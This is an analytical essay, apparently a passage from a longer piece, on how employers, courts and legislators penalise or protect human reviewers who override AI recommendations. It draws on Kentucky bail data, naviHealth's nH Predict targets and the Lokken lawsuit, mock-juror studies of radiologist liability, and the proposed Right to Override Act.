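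The expected penalty for a wrong override is therefore usually much larger when the reviewer takes the risky action than when she takes the safe one. In the model, the penalty for going against advice is Δ_II if she takes the risky action and Δ_I if she takes the safe one. If the safe action is a refusal that no one can ever prove wrong, Δ_I is close to zero.

If both error costs are 1, Δ_II is 2 and Δ_I is zero, the officer approves against advice only if the risk of default is below 25 percent, but she refuses against advice as soon as it is above 50 percent. Suppose one applicant is recommended for approval and another for refusal, and she puts the risk of each at 35 percent after weighing everything, including the recommendation. Both should get the loan, but only the first does. Penalising wrong overrides without regard to direction can therefore make a lender more cautious overall,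 even if no manager wants that.

Doctors face a similar imbalance. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may have to justify it to an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a cancer may face a malpractice claim. If managers watch the cost of tests closely enough, the imbalance could shrink or reverse.

A flat penalty falls equally on both kinds of override if the same form applies to both, but employers sometimes make one kind harder than the other. Allegheny County's approval rule, for example, made it harder to screen out a flagged report, the choice that could leave a child in danger. The county may well have had good reason for this, since the two errors are not equally serious. But if it had already accounted for the greater harm when deciding when to recommend an investigation, it would be counting that harm twice by adding the approval rule.

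### When a penalty improves decisions

In the basic model, the reviewer weighs the two mistakes as her employer does and draws the right conclusions from the evidence, so a penalty can only make her decisions worse. But real reviewers are often overconfident. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment would have earned more by always following the AI, so a penalty might have helped them.

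In the loan example, a penalty of the right size would improve the officer's record if she overestimates how often the AI is wrong. When she has only a feeling of unease about a recommendation, it is wrong 25 percent of the time, but suppose she believes it is wrong 70 percent of the time. With no penalty, she overrides all 120 such recommendations and makes 90 mistakes, compared with 30 if she had followed them. Setting the penalty Δ at 2 raises her threshold for overriding to 75 percent, so she follows the recommendation in these cases. She still overrides when she sees a duplicate debt, because she correctly puts the chance of an error there at 77 percent.

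The right size for the penalty would be hard to find, though. A penalty of 2.4 would also stop the good overrides. If her unease had made her 80 percent sure, a penalty of 2 would not have stopped the bad ones. A penalty screens out the overrides that reviewers feel least sure about, so it helps only if they tend to be surer when they are right. An employer would need evidence of that and evidence that reviewers override too often.

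People in charge can also use recommendations to correct reviewers whose priorities differ from their own. In Kentucky, for example, legislators wanted judges to require money bail from fewer defendants.

### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer scored the defendant on a 12-question checklist about things such as past convictions and missed court dates. A score of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The judge could hear the risk level but not the exact score. Albright calls bail harsh if the judge required the defendant to post money before release, and lenient if not.

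On 8 June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Following the law required a large change in judges' decisions. About 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

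Albright found a way to distinguish between two explanations of how recommendations work. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction, the law should have had little effect, since judges could already hear the risk levels. If it also reduces the penalty for a mistake, judges should have granted lenient bail more often wherever the recommendation applied.

She compared about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of arresting people. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk ones, from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. By this estimate, judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied.

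Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is almost the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. Defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of that gap had other causes, because the two groups also had different risk labels and people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the gap of 6.5 percentage points that existed before the law leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points, or about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate of lenient bail for defendants who scored 14.

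The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have done before. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The low label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Her main result, a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions for marginal cases, comes from this estimate.

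The adjustment assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs, and that those who ignored them would have responded as the others did. The cut-off estimates also rest on less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gap is hard to measure precisely. But a second check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly need a label to know that someone arrested for a minor offence with no record is low risk, yet among people arrested for misdemeanours who had zero points, lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from a base of 66 percent.

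Albright studied the bail decision itself, so these results show that judges followed the recommendation more often, and not that they decided better.

### Agreement as cover

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In her model, a judge can lose only her reputation. If she releases a defendant without money bail and he commits a crime, she takes the blame. But if she followed a recommendation, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", as Albright told McKay. The defendant is just as likely to commit a crime, but the judge's reputation would suffer less if he did.

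Excusing employees for errors that the model also made can discourage overrides. Suppose a mistake counts 1 against the loan officer after an override but only 0.5 after agreement, because her manager half excuses errors that the model also made. She then overrides only if the recommendation is more than 67 percent likely to be wrong. If her manager excuses those errors completely, she has no personal reason to override. An employer can therefore create a strong override penalty without ever disciplining anyone for disagreeing with the system.

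In Kentucky, judges risked little by overriding a recommendation, though agreeing with it may have protected them from blame. They could override it with a few words on the phone, and if a judge wrongly set money bail for someone who then stayed in jail, nobody could see the mistake.

Other recommendations can leave a judge more exposed to criticism. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for a man who later killed people. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. This is a single anecdote, but officials who remember it would understandably hesitate to depart from a high risk score.

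### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

The study shows much more clearly that the recommendation changed decisions than why it did. Judges may have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to think of a reason for rejecting it. Each rejection took only a few words of explanation, but judges made these decisions in minutes, so even that small effort may have mattered.

The judges may also have been following the wishes of the legislature, which had set out in a statute what bail should normally look like. A judge could decide from this that detention was more harmful than she had thought, or that it was her job to respect the policy, without thinking about blame. If so, the result may not carry over to a loan officer who gets advice from commercial software.

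The recommendation may also have carried information. The labels ranked moderate-risk defendants as riskier than low-risk ones, but didn't show how likely either group was to miss court. Learning that legislators considered moderate risk low enough for release could have changed a judge's estimate of that likelihood. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with zero points, for whom there was also a clear rise.

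Albright's current abstract is more cautious about the mechanism than the April 2025 version. The earlier version says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability, while the current one refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort and respect for the legislature as well as blame.

Two other American studies that Albright discusses support the finding that advice itself affects decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when officials miscalculated sentencing guidelines, the mistaken recommendations changed the sentences people received. Hausman found that release rates in immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release, but the risk predictions changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations. Neither study shows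 that blame explains why the advice had an effect.

Elections offer a more direct test, because they increase the scrutiny a judge faces without changing the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little. This pattern fits the idea that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame. But judges may also want to be tough just before an election, whatever the algorithm recommends. A rise in agreement with recommendations to release would be harder to explain that way.

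In an experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, experienced managers made a sales forecast after receiving advice from either a human expert or an AI. Some advisers had a good enough reputation to take the blame for an error, and others did not. The managers used the advice partly to share responsibility, not only to make the forecast more accurate. They preferred to share responsibility with humans, unless they thought the AI was socially competent, meaning easy to interact with. An ordinary scoring tool may therefore protect its users from blame less than a respected colleague would, although a chatbot that can explain and defend its advice might protect them more than the scoring tool does.

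It is unclear whether agreeing with an AI actually protects a reviewer from blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people considered a decision-maker slightly less responsible for following advice from a human than from an AI, but did not punish that person any less. Surveys of the American public have also found no clear reduction in blame for a judge whose bad decision followed an algorithm's advice, though jurors who hear a full case may react differently. But a reviewer who expects agreement to protect her, even wrongly, will still accept recommendations that she ought to override.

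## How employers come to penalise overrides

An employer can penalise overrides without forbidding them. It can set an adherence target, discipline people for particular overrides, or measure speed in a way that counts the time spent disagreeing against them. Managers and colleagues can also make disagreeing unpleasant. Former employees describe all of this at naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital.

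UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Much of naviHealth's work is for Medicare Advantage plans, the private, taxpayer-funded alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. The company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a new patient with six million earlier patients in a database to project, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of whom asked to remain anonymous.

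At naviHealth, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stay. Medical directors are doctors who decide the cases that coordinators refer to them. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator may approve more care, but only a medical director may refuse it. A coordinator therefore overrides nH Predict's projection when she approves a longer stay or presses a medical director to allow one. UnitedHealth would not call this an override, because it says the tool only helps people plan a patient's care and nobody uses it to deny coverage.

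### Targets for matching the model

Senior managers usually set adherence targets based on how far final decisions differ from the model's output. The resulting number appears in the reviewer's annual goals or performance review.

Internal documents that STAT obtained show that naviHealth's coordinators had a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3 percent of the projected days in 2022, and within less than 1 percent in 2023. The company added up the days across patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay for 101 days in all. Coordinators could override individual projections, but only within that total. If one patient needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine had to leave a total of four days early. The 2023 total included patients who soon went back to hospital, so one patient's relapse could allow another to stay longer.

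A coordinator can miss a target like this by bad luck, even if the model is right on average. Suppose each coordinator has 100 patients a year, the model projects 17 days for each patient, and the days patients need vary around that figure with a standard deviation of six. Each coordinator's patients then need 1,700 days in total on average, with a standard deviation of 60 days, or 3.5 percent. If every coordinator gave every patient exactly the right amount of care, about 20 percent of coordinators would miss a 3 percent target and about 39 percent would miss a 1 percent target.

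The same target is much more reasonable for a whole company, because across 100,000 such patients, chance would typically move the total by only about 0.1 percent. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data. But STAT also saw it in a document of one coordinator's goals for 2023, and in a presentation that tracked a group of coordinators against it monthly.

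Insurers have a reason to watch how long patients stay. Nursing homes have a history of keeping people longer than necessary because it was profitable, and most patients would rather be at home. But if coordinators can miss their target only when patients stay too long, the target does nothing to discourage them from sending patients home too early.

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. It said medical directors made those decisions using Medicare's criteria. naviHealth said that the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that it did not apply to any individual patient's care.

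Even if medical directors ignored the target, it could still have affected patients. A coordinator worried about her numbers can refer a case to a medical director when she would otherwise have approved more days herself. The director then makes the refusal, but the case reached him because of the target.

### Discipline for individual overrides

Supervisors can also penalise a reviewer for particular overrides. After examining one or more of her decisions, they may make her explain herself or retrain, give her a formal warning or, in serious cases, dismiss her.

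Former naviHealth employees told STAT that managers objected when they tried to extend care beyond the projected date. If employees kept doing it, managers asked whether they needed retraining.

Retraining someone who keeps extending stays without good reason is ordinary management. It becomes an override penalty if people who carelessly agree with the AI are treated more leniently, as seems to have happened in one episode at naviHealth. In 2021, coordinators there complained that the company was refusing care to patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. One doctor had repeatedly overturned the coordinators' recommendations for more care. A supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that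 it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former coordinator STAT named in its article on the target. She said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her account supports the claim that missing the target had consequences, but it doesn't establish that she would have kept her job if late paperwork had been the only problem.

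Lynch also described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who still could not climb the stairs in his home when his projected discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch conceded that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay. Extending it might have been good for the patient but wrong under the coverage rules, so an employer needs to decide what counts as a correct decision before it can judge an override.

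### Speed measures

Speed targets can penalise overrides even if they don't refer to the model. Operations managers set caseloads, filing deadlines or call times, and measure how much work each person gets through. Since overrides usually take longer, a limit on average call time also limits overrides. If a call takes seven minutes when the reviewer agrees with the model and 15 when she overrides it, she can override in at most one call in eight and still meet an eight-minute average, however often the model is wrong.

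An unnamed naviHealth coordinator told STAT that she had 27 patients on her list, and that in one recent week she had 40. She had to collect documents and hold meetings for each of them, and supervisors also wanted coordinators to engage personally with patients or their families. She said it was impossible to do all of this properly. Lynch also blamed her caseload for the late paperwork. If Lynch was right, a heavy workload can lead to discipline even when no manager objects to an override.

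The timing of reviews could also make it harder to depart from the projection. STAT reported that naviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm had projected. Anyone who wanted a patient to stay longer had to interrupt that process. UnitedHealth Group, however, told the court that coordinators use nH Predict to help plan their reviews but set the dates by their own clinical judgement.

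Call times were also at the centre of a 2026 dispute at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation. Staff complained of pressure to work quickly, which Kaiser denies. The dispute shows how staff and employers come to argue over speed, but it is not evidence about overrides.

### Pressure from managers and colleagues

Social pressure can discourage overrides without appearing in any policy. A manager might keep an informal count of how often each person disagrees, or ask in front of the team why the same person always has a problem with the system. Colleagues can also discourage overrides by treating them as extra work for everyone else.

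At naviHealth, some of this pressure concerned appeals. Patients who appealed against a refusal typically stayed several days longer, and Lynch told STAT that managers tracked appeals for each coordinator. She recalled a supervisor telling her she had too many and asking whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Patients decided whether to appeal, so Lynch was having to answer for their disagreement. naviHealth said it asked about appeals to find unresolved problems and improve its services.

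A training document also gave coordinators a response to use if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people around the country, then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair, since the nurse may have information that the model lacks. But if a good answer never changes the outcome, nurses will soon take the question as an instruction to stop arguing.

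Public agencies can create similar pressure without any profit at stake. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed staff who used the risk score at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Workers described pressure from the organisation to agree with the tool, which was one influence on how much they relied on it. Yet according to the hotline's records, workers overrode about a third of the tool's flags in its first years of use. People can disagree fairly often despite such pressure, and we cannot tell from interviews how many more overrides there would have been without it.

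Surveys of health workers have the same limitation. A 2026 survey of nurses measured their intentions to override AI recommendations and the psychological safety of their teams, meaning how safe people feel questioning a decision or admitting a mistake. Nurses in safer teams are plausibly more willing to override. But a confident nurse may be more likely both to feel safe and to say she would override, so a link between the two answers would not show that one causes the other. Nurses may also not do what they say they would, for example at the end of a night shift.

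In a Canadian survey, 74 percent of respondents worried about dismissing a correct AI recommendation and 78 percent worried about the AI offering a wrong one. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52 percent had both worries. Many people therefore seem to see a risk in disagreeing with the AI as well as in agreeing with it. This doesn't show that they fear punishment, since they may worry about dismissing good advice only because a patient could be harmed.

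The naviHealth interviews have further weaknesses. People who left unhappily may be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who stayed, and an employee can misread why her manager questioned a decision. She also can't reliably say how many overrides she would have made under a different manager, or how many of those would have been right. The internal documents are better evidence that the target existed, but they don't show how much it changed coordinators' decisions. Measuring that effect would require personnel files and decision records from before and after the target was introduced.

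### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families are now trying to get some of those records. In November 2023 they sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and they want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. His family paid for nearly a year of care after UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation.

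Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set the 1 percent target to limit employees' discretion. It also alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses those who deviate from the projections, whether or not a patient needs more care. The complaint cites STAT's article as its source for these allegations, so they don't independently confirm STAT's reporting.

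The best-known claim in the complaint, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", refers to appeals. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that patients who challenge a refusal win more than 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth denies this too.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage plans' 2023 refusals to approve care in advance. Suppose the same share applied here and 90 percent of appeals succeeded. Out of 100 refusals, appeals would overturn about 11 and uphold one, and nobody would re-examine the other 88. The true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 11 to 99 percent.

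According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, which would leave even more refusals unexamined. But that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the algorithm made the mistake. A projection of 17 days can be reasonable for a certain type of patient and still be a bad reason to stop paying for one of them on day 17. Still, a very high rate of successful appeals should worry an insurer, because it means that many of the challenged refusals could not be justified on review.

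In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked all but two of the original claims, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal court* (2025). The remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. A court could decide that without deciding whether employees suffered for disagreeing with the algorithm.

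The pressure on employees may still matter as evidence. The patients asked for documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth offered the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors and documents to show that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused. It objected to handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators cannot refuse care.

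In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the patients much of what they wanted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to November 2017 on the performance, pay and discipline of coordinators, and of medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. Elkins called the documents about coordinators "directly relevant" to the claims. She refused the patients' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

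The 2017 date is useful because the documents could show whether incentives and discipline changed after naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, or after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. Elkins noted that, according to a Senate investigation, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. We can't tell from that increase alone how much was due to the algorithm and how much to pressure on staff, because naviHealth and its tool were introduced together.

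The files may also omit informal penalties. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel records, and that those records may or may not mention informal reprimands. If a supervisor asked a coordinator whether she needed retraining, there may be no written record of it.

The rulings since then have been about procedure. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of the whole group, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its response to the complaint, gave the patients more time to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines.

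UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the paragraphs about the target and discipline in full. Because one of those paragraphs combines the target, the motive for it and the punishment of employees, the denial does not show which of these UnitedHealth disputes. In 2023 a naviHealth spokesperson described the 1 percent target as one of the measures the company used to assess employees. None of the rulings decides whether naviHealth punished anyone for overriding the algorithm.

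## Legal blame and legal protection for reviewers who disagree

A reviewer may fear a lawsuit even if her employer never penalises overrides. If she rejects a correct recommendation and a patient is harmed as a result, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the AI had the right answer and she ignored it. Most research on this concerns radiologists, because AI is used more routinely in radiology than in other parts of medicine.

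### How a correct flag counts against the doctor

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor failed to take proper care and that this failure caused harm. A radiologist takes proper care if she uses the skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. She doesn't have to be right every time, since even careful radiologists miss some abnormalities.

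If an AI has flagged the scan, the flag is one of the circumstances, and the jury must decide whether a careful radiologist who had seen it could still have called the scan clear. She may have had a good reason, such as knowing that this AI often mistakes calcium deposits for blood. The legal standard therefore doesn't make an override worse than any other mistake, but jurors may still judge an override more harshly when they apply it.

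Jurors already know that the patient came to harm, and hindsight bias tends to make an outcome seem easier to foresee once people know it happened. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves. They then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

The AI's output can also give the patient's lawyer a record to use as evidence. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on their stored images. Without AI, the patient needs an expert to say that the bleed was visible, and that expert examines the scan afterwards, usually knowing about the bleed. The lawyer can instead show the jury a mark that the software made before anyone knew the outcome. The mark is fair evidence that the bleed was detectable, but it is much weaker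 evidence if the AI also marks many healthy scans.

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for brain bleeds and half of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist correctly dismisses 48 of the 50 false alarms and wrongly dismisses two of the 50 real bleeds. Her override precision is 96 percent, because 48 of her 50 overrides were right. Nobody sues over the correct overrides, so a jury will only hear a case about one of the two bleeds she dismissed.

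### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much a correct AI flag hurts a radiologist's defence, in a study that the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a short description of a lawsuit. For 652 of them, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682 she had missed a cancer. The researchers varied at random what people learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who said she had not:

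| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had caught was blamed much more than one who missed it while working without AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist was blamed slightly less than one working without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

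To measure the override penalty, we need to compare a radiologist who disagreed with the AI to one who made the same mistake while agreeing with it. That comparison gives a penalty of 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer.

Telling people the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist, especially in the bleed case. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise tend to imagine that AI gets everything right. But the error rates also helped the radiologist when she had agreed with the AI. Among people who heard an error rate, she still fared about 15 points worse for disagreeing than for agreeing in the bleed case, and 17 points worse in the cancer case. The gap in the bleed case was 23 points without error rates, but with around 130 people in each group, the drop to 15 could be chance. Error rates may therefore protect radiologists in general without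 much reducing the extra risk of overriding the AI.

The remaining gap also depends on the rates the researchers chose. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist has an obvious reason to doubt it. If only one in ten were, telling the jury that rate might not help her.

A radiologist who expects jurors to react like this has a reason to order more tests. Suppose the harm to her from missing a bleed is 50 if the AI missed it too and 73 if the AI flagged it, in line with the percentages of mock jurors who blamed her, and the harm to her from a needless follow-up is 5. If the harm from a missed bleed were always 50, then by the formula for safe and risky actions she would call a scan clear when the chance of a bleed was below 5/55, or about 9 percent. Once the AI has flagged the scan, she calls it clear only when the chance is below 5/78, or about 6 percent. Patients whose chance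 of a bleed is between those two figures get further tests only because the flag could be used in court.

Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, makes the same argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He thinks radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. In the brain bleed case, a false alarm could do more serious harm, because a stroke might go untreated. But a patient is much less likely to find out about that mistake and sue.

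*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found a similar pattern in an experiment on treatment decisions. Mock jurors considered both whether a doctor gave the standard treatment and whether she followed the AI. They thought accepting a recommendation for standard care was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting its advice did not necessarily make the doctor less likely to be blamed.

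### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues next studied whether the radiologist's routine affects how much people blame her. In their March 2026 *Nature Health* study, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a brain bleed worse, so the patient first had a scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

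Half of the participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half were told that she had read it once without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and had reached the same conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the single-reading group (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53 percent of the double-reading group (74 of 140). The latter figure is close to the 56 percent in the earlier study who blamed a radiologist who had no AI.

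A gap of 22 points is very unlikely to be chance, but the reason is unclear. The radiologist in the second group had looked at the scan twice and had made up her mind before the AI could influence her. Jurors may have given her credit for either. An early version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, acknowledges that giving an interpretation before using the AI might be enough on its own.

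This matters for employers because reading every scan twice takes longer. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein described the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. If jurors mainly care about independent judgement, a hospital could ask radiologists to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's, and to look again only when the two differ.

Recording a provisional answer could also hurt the radiologist. Suppose she first suspects a bleed, then changes her mind because the AI marks the scan as clear. If the patient does have a bleed, the record shows that she was right before she deferred to the AI. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge this, because the AI was correct in both versions of the story.

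### What the experiments cannot show about trials

Even if 75 percent of mock jurors would blame a doctor, the doctor's chance of losing in court is not necessarily 75 percent. The mock jurors each read a short description alone and answered a question about duty of care, whereas real jurors look at evidence, hear experts from both sides and try to agree on a verdict. Real jurors also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm, and in the t-PA case the defence could argue that the stroke itself caused some of the damage.

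Lawyers would also argue about the error rates, which the mock jurors had to accept. The patient's lawyer might say that the figures came from a different hospital or from harder scans. The defence can use an error rate only if someone has measured it, and a hospital that never checks its AI's flags will have no figures of its own to show the jury.

Researchers rely on invented cases partly because real ones are hard to study. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and stay out of the public record, and the rest take years. Court cases about AI may still arrive fairly soon, since lawsuits have tended to follow new imaging technology more quickly over time. Berlin found that the first lawsuit over CT scans in Cook County, Illinois, came eight years after the technology was introduced, and the first over MRI came after four.

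Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure whether the risk of blame changes what radiologists do. In a survey of breast imaging specialists that *Radiologist burnout* cites, more than 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That fear could lead radiologists to accept flags they disagree with, even if real juries are more forgiving than mock ones.

### When reviewers get the blame for agreeing

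A doctor can also be blamed in court for following an AI that was wrong. If the patient sues the company that built the system or the hospital that chose it, the defendant might argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. The strongest version of this argument is that her failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that, if the court accepts the argument, frees the defendant from liability for the harm no matter how bad the model was.

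Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm, and a jury would put 60 percent of the fault on the AI's developer and 40 percent on the doctor. If each pays according to fault, the developer owes $600,000. If the doctor's failure to override counts as a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing, and the patient has to seek the full $1 million from the doctor or the hospital that employs her.

It is unclear how often this defence would work. Courts usually ask whether the later mistake was foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that a busy doctor will miss some of a machine's errors. But *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, found in 2020 that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable and had tended to leave responsibility with the clinician who made the final decision.

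Some liability for careless agreement is useful because a reviewer who bears none has little personal reason to override the AI. The superseding-cause defence is a problem because it can free the developer or hospital from its share of the blame. A hospital could give a doctor ten minutes to check 40 recommendations, then argue that her failure to notice the wrong one was the sole cause of the harm.

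California legislators tried to stop defendants from arguing that a health worker's failure to override an AI broke the chain of causation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their bill, Assembly Bill 2575, on 30 September 2026. It would have applied to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. State law already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously.

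The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), left these defendants other ways to reduce their liability. They could still dispute that the AI caused the harm, present evidence that the doctor shared the fault, or show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limits. In the $1 million example, the developer could still ask the jury to put 40 percent of the fault on the doctor, but it couldn't use her mistake to reduce its own share to zero.

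The clause did not apply to malpractice suits against the licensed professionals who treat patients, so a doctor who followed a bad recommendation would have faced the same standard of care as before. The bill would have protected her only indirectly, by making it harder for a company or hospital to leave her with all the liability.

### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on 9 October 2025 to protect health professionals from employers who punish them for overriding AI recommendations. The Senate referred the bill to its health committee the same day, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

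Besides doctors and nurses in hospitals, the bill covers home health aides and anyone a health plan employs to decide on coverage, so naviHealth's medical directors would probably qualify. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the AI's output, and an output can be a prediction as well as a recommendation. An insurer would therefore find it harder to argue that deciding against a tool that only projects the length of a patient's stay is not an override.

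Employers would need a policy that lets professionals override the AI in good time whenever they judge it right for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. They would have to teach staff how to override the AI and what its limitations are. They would also need a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to meet every quarter and review how the policy was working.

Under the main protection, an employer could not take "adverse employment action" against someone for overriding the AI in line with these rules. The term covers dismissal, formal discipline, retaliatory investigations, worse schedules, lost promotions and bad performance reviews. If a nurse missed an adherence target because she had overridden the AI, an insurer that marked her down for it would risk breaking the law.

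For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from an airline whistleblower law. Under that law, a worker has to show that her protected action contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A nurse fired for both overriding the AI and filing paperwork late would have a reasonable chance of winning.

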